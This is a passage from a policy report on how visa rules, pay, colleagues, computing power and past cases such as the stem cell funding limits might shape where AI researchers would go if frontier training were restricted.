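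Many of the people Xie and colleagues counted were probably not settled residents. Their "junior" group includes anyone who began publishing from China within five years of a first American paper, and some must have been doctoral students who went home after graduating. Departures of experienced scientists, those with more than 25 papers, are better evidence about residents. The number leaving each year was three to four times the 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level in most fields by 2021. Even so, Xie and colleagues stress that very few of the Chinese scientists in the United States had gone back.

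One of those who did was Song-Chun Zhu, a leading AI researcher who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. When news of his plans spread, an article on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending such people home. But Zhu, like Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu, could have continued his research in the United States.

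The initiative probably affected researchers at AI companies less than professors. Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American academics, and 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of them feared that a mistake on a form could get them into legal trouble. Company researchers seldom fill in these forms. They are harder to find in a database of papers, and the study groups machine learning with petroleum engineering.

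In the same survey, 61% of respondents had thought about leaving the United States. Professional associations sent the questionnaire to their members, so people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. Across all fields, Xie and colleagues counted only 1,490 moves to China in 2021.

Researchers already in the United States seem to have responded less to the tensions of these years than newcomers did. Most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were still at American institutions in 2025, although fewer Chinese students were arriving. A scholar quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* thinks the loss of students may eventually matter more than the departure of academics, because those students would have become postdoctoral researchers and professors.

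### American visa rules in 2026

Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to make foreign graduates much more expensive to hire. Several of the measures are only proposals, and a court has blocked another.

| Rule | Legal status | People it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on some Chinese graduate students | In effect since June 2020, with no end date | Newcomers |
| H-1B lottery weighted by pay | In effect since February 2026 | Newcomers and recent graduates with lower pay |
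| $100,000 H-1B entry fee | Struck down in June 2026 and renewed in September | Newcomers who apply from abroad |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed in August 2026 | Newcomers and recent graduates |
| OPT fees of up to $100,000 | Proposed in October 2026 | Recent graduates |

Proclamation 10043, issued in 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to those with ties to institutions that the American government links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian research for military purposes. Undergraduates and green card holders are exempt. President Biden kept the bar in place. Its effect on AI is hard to measure because it began during the pandemic, when few students could travel.

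In September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. The fee did not apply to people already in the United States who wanted to extend their status or change to an H-1B, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *US considers new six-figure fees following appellate court decision*. It therefore applied mainly to newcomers, and it gave foreign graduates a reason to stay in the country until they had an H-1B.

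The courts have disagreed about whether this fee is legal. Judge Beryl Howell upheld it in December 2025, according to Foley & Lardner, a law firm. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin struck it down in a case brought by 20 states. He treated it as a tax that the president had no power to impose, since the amount had no basis in the government's costs (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The government appealed. In July, the appeals court refused to let the government collect the fee during the appeal, according to Osmonbekov, though some summaries say less precisely that it upheld the ruling.

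*Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the administration renewed the entry fee in September. The renewal did not settle whether the government can legally charge the fee.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already proposed a different fee in August. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. DHS calculated this amount by dividing about $8.8 billion in yearly immigration costs by the 85,000 visas available. An immigration lawyer told Osmonbekov that the proposal has a better chance in court than the first fee, because it relies on the department's power to set fees and follows the usual public comment process.

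The proposal would also affect more people who already live in the United States. A company that hired a Chinese graduate from Stanford could avoid the 2025 fee if the graduate stayed in the country, but it would have to pay the proposed fee. Petitions from universities would be exempt, as would petitions to extend the status of someone already counted under the limit.

DHS expects employers to use all 85,000 H-1B visas even with the proposed $103,000 fee. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, argues that demand would fall sharply and some visas could go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). Public comments closed on September 24, and the fee won't take effect unless DHS issues a final rule.

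The October proposal would affect graduates at an earlier stage. According to O'Brien of the Institute for Progress, universities would pay $70,000 when they first recommended a student for OPT and $30,000 for a later extension. He thinks fees of this size would "essentially destroy the OPT program". The proposal's comment period ended on November 9. If both proposals became law, the fees for a graduate who used three years of OPT and then moved to an H-1B at a company would total $203,265.

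### Researchers who can avoid the rules

Established AI researchers can avoid many of these obstacles. The O-1 visa for extraordinary ability has no annual limit, is exempt from both H-1B fees, and was not covered by the 2020 bar. A researcher with well-known papers and a senior post at a lab has a good chance of qualifying, but a new graduate with one conference paper may not. O-1 holders still need an employer or agent to petition for them, so the visa would give them little protection if a restriction on research eliminated their jobs.

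A green card gives much more security than a temporary visa, and some researchers with strong records can apply for one without an employer's sponsorship. But the law limits the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country, so applicants from India and China often wait for years. As a result, citizens of these two countries, which supply many of America's foreign AI researchers, are the most likely to remain on temporary visas.

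The new lottery also gives highly paid workers better odds and entry-level workers worse ones, according to Akin Gump's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* (2025). A frontier lab would benefit from this and could probably afford a fee of $103,265 for someone it badly wanted, but a start-up might not be able to. DHS estimates that its fee would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 small organisations, or 76% of those it analysed.

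Because of these exceptions, the rules probably deter far more future researchers than they drive out current elite ones. Brown University notes that the H-1B proposal would affect recent graduates seeking company sponsorship. These are the people who would otherwise join the labs over the next few years.

### Attempts to attract researchers

Other governments have tried to benefit from the American changes. The Straits Times reports that over the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, but has struggled to recruit foreigners. The visa, called the K visa, has been open since October 2025 to young people in science and technology, and doesn't require an invitation from a Chinese employer.

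It's too early to measure what the K visa has achieved, but China's earlier efforts brought in few foreign-educated researchers. Nearly all 2025 NeurIPS authors working in China had earned their undergraduate degrees there.

China has had more success with its own citizens abroad. The Thousand Talents programmes, which began in the 2000s, offered them money and posts to come home. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Shi, Liu and Wang found that the programme for young scientists attracted very good researchers but generally not the very best. Money may be less persuasive to those who already have excellent posts. They also found that the scientists who returned published more than similar people who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams.

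Britain's main offer is the Global Talent visa, which lets recognised researchers come without a job lined up. In June 2025, the government added a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and members of their teams over five years. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person, including research costs, which would pay for a good university group but not for training a frontier model.

The European Union announced Choose Europe, a €500 million programme for 2025 to 2027 that covers all fields of research. National schemes have attracted plenty of interest. Aix-Marseille University in France, for instance, received about 300 applications for around 20 places in a programme for US-based researchers. A shortage of places seems to have limited moves more than a shortage of willing scientists. But many applicants worked in fields that had lost American grants, such as climate science and public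 health, so they are a poor guide to what staff at a frontier lab would do.

After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 0.9 percentage points more likely to begin a doctorate in Britain, a rise of about 10% on the sample average, according to Flynn and colleagues. Britain had no special scheme for these students, but it had strong universities that taught in English. If a restriction made the United States less attractive, countries with established universities and labs would probably gain the most, whether or not they had a recruitment programme.

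### Limits on leaving

A government can also try to keep its researchers from going abroad. China requires leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before they travel, extending controls that state employees have faced for much longer. Chinese law already lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security or interests, and officials have wide discretion over what that means. They have used such powers against the founders of Manus.

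If China restricted frontier research, these travel controls would make it hard for its researchers to follow that work abroad. Nobody seems to have measured how many people the controls have stopped, and a count of refusals would miss researchers who never apply for permission because they are sure they would be refused.

The same controls that keep researchers in China may also discourage those abroad from returning. A Chinese scientist in California might accept a job in Beijing for a few years, but hesitate if joining a leading lab could mean not being free to leave again. This could matter a great deal if the US restricted AI research, because Chinese citizens are the group that could most easily continue frontier work in another country.

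Exit controls can also hide how many people want to leave. The Soviet Union severely limited emigration, and its collapse set off a large outflow of scientists. Flynn and colleagues cite several studies of that episode. China's home retention rose before the government extended travel controls to private AI companies, so the controls are not the main reason it is high. But high retention from now on will be weaker evidence that researchers are content to stay.

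American entry rules can have a similar effect on foreign residents. A researcher whose visa has expired may still live and work legally in the United States but need a new visa to return from a trip abroad. If the researcher fears a refusal or a $100,000 fee, the safest choice is not to travel. The rules can therefore deter newcomers and also discourage some residents from leaving, so a low exit rate may partly reflect fear of being unable to return.

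Democracies can also limit what people do after they emigrate. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred American citizens and green card holders from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence, even if they lived there. A similar rule for frontier AI would let researchers leave but make it illegal for many of them to continue the restricted work. Foreign citizens with temporary visas could resume the work after returning to their own countries, because the chip rule covers them only while they are in the United States.

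## How pay, colleagues and computing power draw researchers to a place

Visa rules limit where researchers may work. Within those limits, they choose based on what each place offers, such as pay, colleagues, family nearby and, for people who train frontier models, enough computing power. Economists have measured how strongly pay and colleagues affect where other top inventors and scientists work. Their estimates give a rough idea of what AI researchers would do if a restriction made one country less attractive.

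### A model of choosing where to work

In the standard economic model, each place has a value V to a given person, covering everything the person cares about there, minus the cost of moving. The chance of choosing place j is:

P(j) = exp(V_j) ÷ [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_n)]

Here exp(V) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power V. People don't always choose the place with the highest V, because V leaves out personal reasons that an economist can't observe, such as a sick parent in Lyon or a strong dislike of California traffic. The model treats these reasons as random.

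When the only options are staying and leaving, the odds of leaving depend on the difference between their values. If a restriction lowers the value of staying by 1, the odds of leaving rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Researcher | Chance of leaving before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of leaving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, with a home and family nearby | 5% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 13% |
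| Already undecided | 50% | 1.00 | 2.72 | 73% |

The same restriction raises the settled researcher's chance of leaving by about 8 percentage points and the undecided one's by 23. But settled researchers may account for most of the extra departures if there are many more of them. Among 900 settled and 100 undecided researchers, expected departures would rise from 95 to about 186, and about 68 of the 91 extra departures would be settled researchers.

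About 2.3% of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed left American institutions each year. If the value of staying fell by one unit, that share would rise to about 6%, or 37 more departures a year for every 1,000 researchers.

The model has a well-known weakness when there are several destinations. If Britain attracts 6% of a group and China 4%, it predicts that new leavers will also split 60 to 40 between them, whoever they are. But in the 2019 survey of conference authors, researchers with a Chinese first degree were about ten times as likely as others to see China as a realistic destination. Economists therefore need separate values for people of different origins, or the model will overestimate how many Canadians, for example, would move to China.

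### How strongly top inventors respond to taxes

Economists can't easily measure the effect of pay by comparing people with high and low salaries, because the highest-paid jobs also tend to have the best colleagues and equipment. Tax changes allow a cleaner test, because when a government cuts its top tax rate, high earners take home more money for the same job.

In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015) followed inventors in eight rich countries through patent records from 1977 to 2000. They ranked inventors by how often later patents cited their work and called the top 1% superstars. The average superstar had 1,019 citations, compared with 11 for the median inventor.

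A government that cuts taxes may also be doing other things that attract inventors. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared superstar inventors with slightly less successful ones in the same country and year. Both groups face the same research policies and business conditions, but the superstars are much more likely to earn enough to pay the top tax rate.

For foreign superstar inventors, the elasticity was between 0.6 and 1, depending on the comparison group. This means that when they kept 1% more of their income after tax, their number in the country rose by 0.6% to 1%. For domestic superstars, the elasticity was only 0.02 to 0.03.

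The American tax reform of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28%. The number of foreign superstar inventors in the United States grew by 6.8% a year before the reform and by 16.4% a year after it. Growth among foreign inventors ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% changed little, from 12.7% to 11.3% a year.

These estimates also give a sense of what a fall of 1 in the choice model means. In the main specification, the value of a country to a superstar rises by about 1.24 times the logarithm of the share of income kept after tax. A fall of 1 is therefore equivalent to losing about 55% of take-home pay:

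1 − exp(−1 ÷ 1.24) ≈ 0.55

This is an extrapolation, because no tax change in the study was that large for most inventors, but it suggests that the restriction in the invented example was severe. For a researcher who could move to a well-paid job on permitted work, a real restriction might be equivalent to losing much less than half of take-home pay. It might be worse for someone who cared mainly about frontier training, even at the same salary.

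The effects also differ greatly between countries. The table shows Akcigit and colleagues' estimates of what would happen if each country cut its top tax rate by 10 percentage points from its 2000 level.

| Country | Change in domestic superstars | Change in foreign superstars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.1% | +18.3% |
| Japan | +0.2% | +25.2% |
| Germany | +1.4% | +33.8% |
| Italy | +3.0% | +27.4% |
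| Switzerland | +4.1% | +27.9% |
| France | +4.4% | +43.5% |
| Canada | +6.0% | +23.6% |
| Britain | +8.1% | +27.1% |

British and Canadian inventors seem far more open to working abroad than American ones. If that is still true, restricting research in Britain or Canada would probably drive out a larger share of the country's researchers than a similar restriction would in the United States.

The American figure needs to be read with care, though. Patent records don't give nationality, so Akcigit and colleagues treated the country where an inventor first appeared in the data as home. A Chinese citizen who studied at Stanford and filed a first patent in California would count as American. Many of the foreign-born researchers at today's labs would therefore fall into the "domestic" group, which offers some reassurance that such people stay. But the study did not include China or India as destinations,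 so it would have missed anyone who went home to either country.

### Moves between American states

Moving between US states requires no visa or new language, so it should be easier than moving abroad. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, studied such moves by star scientists, whom they define as the top 5% of inventors by number of patents over the previous ten years. About 90% of them worked for companies. In 2006, 6.5% of the star scientists moved to another state, compared with 2.3% of Americans with a graduate or professional degree.

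Moretti and Wilson use a version of the choice model with a separate moving cost for each pair of states. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the flow of star scientists towards it eventually rose by 1.8%. Because that annual flow is small, the number of star scientists living in the state rose by only about 0.4% a year. They estimate that New York's 2006 cut in its top income tax rate, from 7.5% to 6.85%, brought in about three more star scientists a year. Over ten years, that would add 30 people, or 2.6%.

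The response to a tax change was smaller in the first year and grew over time, because people and companies need time to relocate. A count taken a few months after a restriction might therefore miss most of the departures it would eventually cause.

Corporate taxes had about as much effect as personal ones, with an elasticity of 1.9. This effect appeared only among company scientists, and it disappeared in states where the size of a company's payroll did not affect its tax bill. One would expect both patterns if companies were moving research jobs to save tax. Companies with labs in several states also shifted scientists towards the states that had cut corporate taxes, but not in response to personal taxes.

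A restriction on frontier research would fall on the employer, so in this respect it is closer to a corporate tax than to a personal one. The company would decide whether to move a project, and its researchers would then decide whether to accept a transfer. Some of Microsoft's staff in China faced that choice in 2024. A researcher who would never have looked for a job abroad might agree to go if the employer arranged the visa and kept the team together.

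Akcigit and colleagues found something similar across borders. Inventors at multinational companies responded more to taxes than those at domestic companies. But they responded less to the tax rate in a country where their company did much of its research, perhaps because that was the best place for their careers or because the company wanted them there.

Personal taxes did not affect where academic scientists chose to work. Moretti and Wilson suggest that colleagues and prestige matter more to these scientists than money. AI researchers at companies earn much more than professors, but many trained as academics and may share some of these priorities.

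Pay is also only a small part of what makes a country attractive. *Taxation and migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 25 European countries and the United States, those with low taxes did not have more highly paid foreigners. Such foreigners made up 0.3% of the population in Belgium, which took 75% of top earnings in tax, but only 0.01% in Bulgaria, which took about 25%. Taxes change where some people go, but cutting them would not make a country like Bulgaria as attractive as Belgium.

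### Why foreigners respond more than natives

The difference between foreigners and natives in these studies comes largely from arithmetic. In the choice model, a person's elasticity is:

elasticity = a × (1 − P)

where a measures how much the person values take-home pay, and P is the chance that the person would choose the country anyway. Suppose a is 1.24 for everyone. A native who is 98% likely to stay at home has an elasticity of about 0.02 (1.24 × 0.02). A foreigner who has a 15% chance of choosing the country has an elasticity of about 1.05 (1.24 × 0.85). The foreigner does not care more about money. Most natives were going to stay in any case, so a tax cut has few of them left to persuade.

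Comparing percentages can also mislead when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose a country has 1,000 native superstars with an elasticity of 0.03 and 50 foreign ones with an elasticity of 1. If a tax cut lets all of them keep 10% more of their income, the country gains about three natives and five foreigners, although the foreign elasticity is more than 30 times as large.

Kleven and colleagues say this explains the gap "at least in part". Natives also have stronger ties to family, language and profession, and in the model these ties are one reason P is so high. For example, in 1992 Denmark introduced a flat tax of 30% for up to three years for highly paid people arriving from abroad, when its ordinary top rate was 68%. The number of foreigners earning enough to qualify more than doubled relative to those earning slightly too little. Danes who had lived abroad for at least three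 years could also use the scheme, but hardly any more of them came home.

The Danish response depended heavily on occupation, with the number of qualifying foreigners rising more than fivefold in sports and entertainment but less than twofold in other industries. Footballers have short careers and can play the same game anywhere. Kleven and colleagues warn that an elasticity estimated for one group or country may not apply to another. AI researchers may differ from both footballers and the inventors of the 1980s.

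In judging a restriction, the most important distinction may be between foreigners who have settled in a country and those who have not yet come. The elasticity for foreign superstars combines the two groups, because Akcigit and colleagues assume that only distance, language and leaving one's home country make moving harder. A foreign researcher with ten years in California, a mortgage and children at school probably has a much higher P than a graduate in Zurich who is comparing offers. The high foreign elasticity is therefore better evidence that fewer foreigners would come than that those already there would leave.

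Pay can attract only people who are free to move. Akcigit and colleagues also studied Russian inventors, who could hardly emigrate before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Until then, the number of top inventors of Russian ethnicity in a country was unrelated to its taxes. Afterwards, the elasticity was about 1.15, close to the figure for other foreign inventors.

### Clusters and teams

Inventors tend to live near others in the same field. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) reports that the ten largest American clusters in computer science contain 69% of the country's inventors in that field. The share is 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology.

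Moretti followed 109,846 inventors over time to test whether clusters make people more productive or the best inventors simply like living in the same cities. When the same person moved to a city with a large cluster in their field, they produced more and better patents. Because the study tracks individuals, this can't be explained by large clusters containing more talented people, though it could partly reflect people moving when their careers are already improving.

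Researchers who leave a cluster may become less productive. A researcher who moves alone from San Francisco to a city with few AI labs loses the colleagues who spot errors, share unpublished tricks and know which experiments have already failed. That researcher may therefore be worth less to the new employer than their record suggests.

*Can They Take It With Them?* measured this kind of loss in a different profession. It reports how the performance of star security analysts, who study companies for investors, changed after they switched employers.

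| Type of move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| All star analysts who switched | Immediate decline, lasting at least five years |
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone, without teammates | Among the largest declines |
| To an equally capable firm | Decline lasting two years |
| To a more capable firm | No significant decline |
| With teammates | No significant decline |

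Work at a frontier lab depends even more on teamwork and equipment than an analyst's work does, so a researcher who moves alone might lose more. However, firms may hire a whole team only when it is doing especially well, which would make group moves look more beneficial than they are. The analysts also changed employers without necessarily changing countries.

In the choice model, colleagues make each person's decision depend on everyone else's. In another invented example, a researcher gives staying a value of 3 and moving abroad a value of 0, which means a 5% chance of leaving. A restriction lowers the value of staying to 2, and the chance rises to 12%. Then several close colleagues leave for the same foreign lab. Losing them lowers the value of staying to 1, and the prospect of rejoining them raises the value of moving to 1, so the chance of leaving rises to 50%.

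The tax studies may be a poor guide to how researchers would respond to a restriction. A tax change makes a small difference to many people who work in different places, so it rarely breaks up a whole team. A ban on frontier training would affect everyone in a lab at once. Departures could be far higher than the tax estimates imply if a respected leader moved to a new lab and invited the others, or lower if the leader stayed and switched the team to permitted work.

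Moving a whole team abroad is also harder than moving one to another company in the same city. A team of ten might include citizens of six countries with different visa options, and several members might have partners with jobs of their own. One or two refusals could leave the team without skills it needs.

### Pay offers and computing power

Meta made the most famous pay offers of 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who left OpenAI for Meta that month, denied that he and two colleagues had received that much. Altman was trying to keep his staff and had reason to portray Meta as desperate, so his figure is weak evidence of what a typical recruit earned.

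Meta persuaded prominent people to change employers. But most of the first recruits it named already worked for American companies, so their moves are weak evidence of whether very high pay could draw researchers to another continent.

Pay can also keep researchers where they are. Labs pay much of their compensation in shares that employees receive over several years. Someone who leaves early usually gives up the shares they have not yet received, so a foreign lab would have to replace those as well as match the salary. A restriction could weaken this incentive to stay if it lowered the value of the restricted company's shares.

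Computing power matters to researchers because, however good their salary, they can't properly test an idea for training a large model without thousands of chips. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that the people he was recruiting wanted as few staff reporting to them and as many chips as possible. Meta was spending heavily on chips at the time, so his remark was also an advertisement.

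Pay and chips also can't easily replace each other. A university in a country without large data centres could double a researcher's salary and still not offer frontier work. For people who mainly want to continue that work, the lack of data centres rules out most of the countries where researchers say in surveys they would like to live.

### Offices in London, Toronto, Paris and Zurich

Companies don't always need researchers to move, because they can open an office where the researchers already live. The histories of four cities include both researchers moving to companies and companies moving to researchers.

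DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010, and Google kept it there after buying it in 2014 instead of moving its researchers elsewhere. Researchers from other countries then moved to London to join DeepMind. When OpenAI chose London in 2023 for its first office outside the United States, it could recruit from a workforce that DeepMind had helped build.

In 2013, Google bought a small company founded by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The students moved to California, but Hinton kept his university post and split his time between the two places. Google opened an AI lab in Toronto in 2017, with Hinton in charge. As the choice model would predict, the students at the start of their careers moved while the established professor mostly stayed, though three people are too few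 to prove anything.

Facebook, now Meta, opened a research lab in Paris in 2015 to be near the city's strong mathematics departments and many young machine learning researchers. Some of the lab's staff later helped build Meta's first Llama language model. In 2023, two of them joined a former DeepMind researcher to found Mistral, also in Paris. The lab had trained people who could then do similar work for a French company without emigrating.

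Google has had an engineering office in Zurich since 2004, close to the technical university ETH Zurich, and the office has drawn engineers from many countries. OpenAI went there to hire people Google had already gathered. In December 2024, it hired Beyer and two of his colleagues from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and announced that it would open its own office in the city. Six months later, all three left together for Meta. Moving as a team probably made each change less disruptive.

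A company wouldn't need such offices if every researcher it wanted were willing to move to California, so they are some evidence that even the best-funded labs in the world struggle to get many researchers to move. The offices also give a restricted company somewhere to send its staff. A researcher who transferred from San Francisco to London would keep the same employer and find colleagues already working there.

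If Congress banned frontier training on American soil, a company could keep its team together in an overseas office, but it would still have to find computing power outside the United States. A researcher in Zurich can train a model on chips in Texas, but the ban would cut off the Zurich office's access to those chips too.

### What Chinese companies offer

A researcher leaving the United States would most easily find both frontier labs and large clusters of colleagues in China. Chinese companies have also begun to recruit openly at American conferences. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025, hoping to attract Chinese graduates of American universities, according to a Nikkei Asia report that KrASIA republished.

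ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor, and its recruiters spoke English and Chinese. Besides its social media work, the company has an "AI for Science" programme that develops large models for biology and materials research. The programme attracted a graduate student from the University of Toronto who uses AI in biology. ByteDance also has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so a researcher can join a Chinese company without leaving the United States. An American restriction would cover frontier work in those offices, but the company could offer staff there a transfer to Beijing.

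Some Chinese students now see little professional sacrifice in returning to China. One at Princeton, who was considering ByteDance, told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The student had also thought about American companies' labs in Beijing, but had heard a rumour that staff there couldn't use the same cloud services as their colleagues in the United States. If so, the student thought, it made more sense to join a Chinese company. The rumour may be false, but the student's reasoning shows that access to computing can decide which employer a researcher prefers within a city.

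Nikkei Asia quoted only a few students, and its report covered a conference where Chinese companies were recruiting, so people interested in Chinese jobs were easy to find. The students' comments help explain why someone might return to China, but not how many will.

Chinese companies seem to offer researchers less than the largest American pay packages. DeepSeek's job advertisements in early 2025 offered researchers up to about 1.5 million yuan (roughly $210,000) a year. That is a very high salary in China, but a senior researcher at an American frontier lab can earn several times as much. The gap may be smaller for the most sought-after researchers, because advertised salaries leave out shares and individually negotiated deals.

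Chinese companies can compensate by giving researchers responsibility, as Tencent did with Yao Shunyu. China may also appeal to researchers who, like Yang Zhilin, want to start a company. More Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley, according to a July 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times.

Computing power is a weaker part of what Chinese labs offer researchers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, and had never been money. A researcher who left California for Beijing might be able to continue frontier work, but with less computing power for each experiment. That would discourage researchers who depend on large-scale experiments more than those who work on making models cheaper to train.

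If Chinese offers have improved since 2019, past exit rates will understate how a restriction would affect Chinese-origin researchers. In the choice model, lowering the value of staying by 1 raises their yearly exit rate from 2.3% to about 6%. If the value of going to China had also risen by 0.5, an invented figure, the rate would be nearly 10%.

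## Cases in which restricted or threatened work moved abroad

Studies of taxes and visas can only suggest what researchers would do if a government restricted their work. A few groups of scientists and engineers have faced something closer to that situation. The relevant facts in each case are what the government restricted, how many people could have moved, how many did, and what enabled them to go. No national government banned the research itself in any of these cases, so people usually had some legal way to continue at home.

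### Stem cell research after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of human cell, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines (populations of cells that scientists keep growing in a lab) that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with money from companies, charities or states. Bush said that more than 60 existing lines would qualify, but only 21 had federal approval five years later, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

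The limit affected most of the field because the federal government paid for most biomedical research at universities, and companies employed fewer than 3% of the scientists who published on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists who found private money also had to keep the work out of federally funded labs. Some states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, went further than Bush and stopped scientists from creating new lines at all.

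Roger Pedersen, the best-known scientist to leave, decided to go before Bush announced the policy. He left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001 and said that political uncertainty threatened his research. That April, the National Institutes of Health had cancelled its first meeting to review grant applications in the field, a few days before it was due. A government that openly considers a restriction may therefore lose some researchers even if it never adopts one.

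In September and October 2005, Levine surveyed 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes, and 365 gave usable answers. He compared them with 1,029 scientists in less controversial areas of biomedicine. Among heads of research groups, 34% of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. A move from Harvard to Stanford would also count, so these figures are weak evidence about emigration.

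After adjusting for age, tenure and other differences, Levine found that stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their likelihood of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale. But when group heads chose the most important factor in a possible move, nearly 37% picked the strength of the network of collaborators and only 15% picked state funding for stem cell research.

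Levine also asked about job offers, which people are less likely to exaggerate than their intentions. He published the results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes. Stem cell group heads were 5.3 times as likely as group heads in other fields to have received an offer from abroad in the previous year. About 12% of stem cell group heads had received both a foreign and a domestic offer, 7.5 times the share in other fields.

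These ratios are based on very few people's answers. About 208 of the stem cell respondents headed research groups, so 12% is about 25 people. The comparison group had about 895 group heads, and only about 14 would have had both kinds of offer (895 × 0.12 ÷ 7.5).

The foreign offers may also have had causes other than the policy. Stem cell research was a new and fashionable field, and countries such as Singapore were trying to become leaders in it. About 35% of the stem cell group heads were born outside the United States, compared with 20% in the other fields, so more of them probably had contacts abroad.

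The addresses on published papers are better evidence of how many scientists left. Among US-based scientists who moved to another city between 1998 and 2002, those who worked with human embryonic stem cells were about as likely as other life scientists to go abroad. The share of stem cell scientists going abroad jumped in 2003 but soon fell back, and by the end of 2005 it was below that of other life scientists. So few people moved each year that the jump could be due to chance.

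These data count scientists as part of the field from three years before their first paper on human embryonic stem cells. The data therefore omit people who gave up the subject without publishing on it. The scientists included were probably more committed to the subject, but even they did not move abroad in large numbers.

One reason may be that they had somewhere to go within the United States. In November 2004, California's voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Among stem cell scientists who moved, the share choosing California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%. Scientists already in California also became less likely to leave once the state offered funding. A national ban on training frontier AI models would leave no permissive state to move to, so researchers determined to continue would have to go abroad.

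### What happened to American stem cell research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examines papers that built on the field's main discoveries from 1998 to 2001. American scientists wrote 35 to 40% fewer of these papers than the study estimates they would have written without the policy. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years. Researchers at elite American institutions, and those with partners abroad, then led a recovery.

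ITIF (2012) cites this estimate as evidence that cuts in federal funding harm innovation, but it wrongly describes the policy as a ban on funding the field. Scientists could still get federal money to study the approved lines. A complete funding ban might have had a larger effect, and a law against the research itself might have had an even larger one.

A different analysis, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research between 2001 and 2010. It concludes that the policy mainly shifted the work to states and countries with more favourable rules and funding. Both results could be right if output fell sharply at first and then caught up. Research can also shift without researchers moving. If a lab in California expands while one in Louisiana changes subject, a larger share of the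 papers will come from California.

Scientists could also work with colleagues in countries with looser rules. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* argues that Americans who wanted to create new cell lines did this while conditions at home were poor. The evidence is thin, covering only 37 publications on creating new lines. These scientists' foreign partners also tended to work in more permissive countries before Bush's 2001 policy, so the policy may not be why they chose them. Still, collaboration would be an obvious option for AI researchers, unless a restriction also covered joint projects with foreign labs.

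*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules made a country more attractive to stem cell scientists. China appealed to American scientists in many areas of biomedicine, but mostly to those in the Chinese diaspora. The 2019 survey of AI conference authors found a similar pattern. Looser rules in China would therefore probably attract some Chinese-origin AI researchers and few others.

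### Microsoft's offer to its staff in China

In May 2024, Microsoft asked some of its engineers in China whether they would like to move to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia. Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions* reports that the offer went to 700 to 800 people, mostly Chinese citizens working on cloud computing and AI. Growing tension between the US and Chinese governments threatened the future of this work in China, though no law prohibited them from doing it there. Feng and Pan's *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions* cites a source who said Microsoft had stopped hiring in China.

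Early reports disagreed about how many people received the offer. Yicai's *Relocation of Microsoft’s Chinese AI Team Won’t Impact Related Operations in China* put the number at about 100, based on social media posts. Microsoft said that only a small number of employees had the option and that they could keep their current jobs (Ma, 2024, *Microsoft denies asking AI team to relocate from China*).

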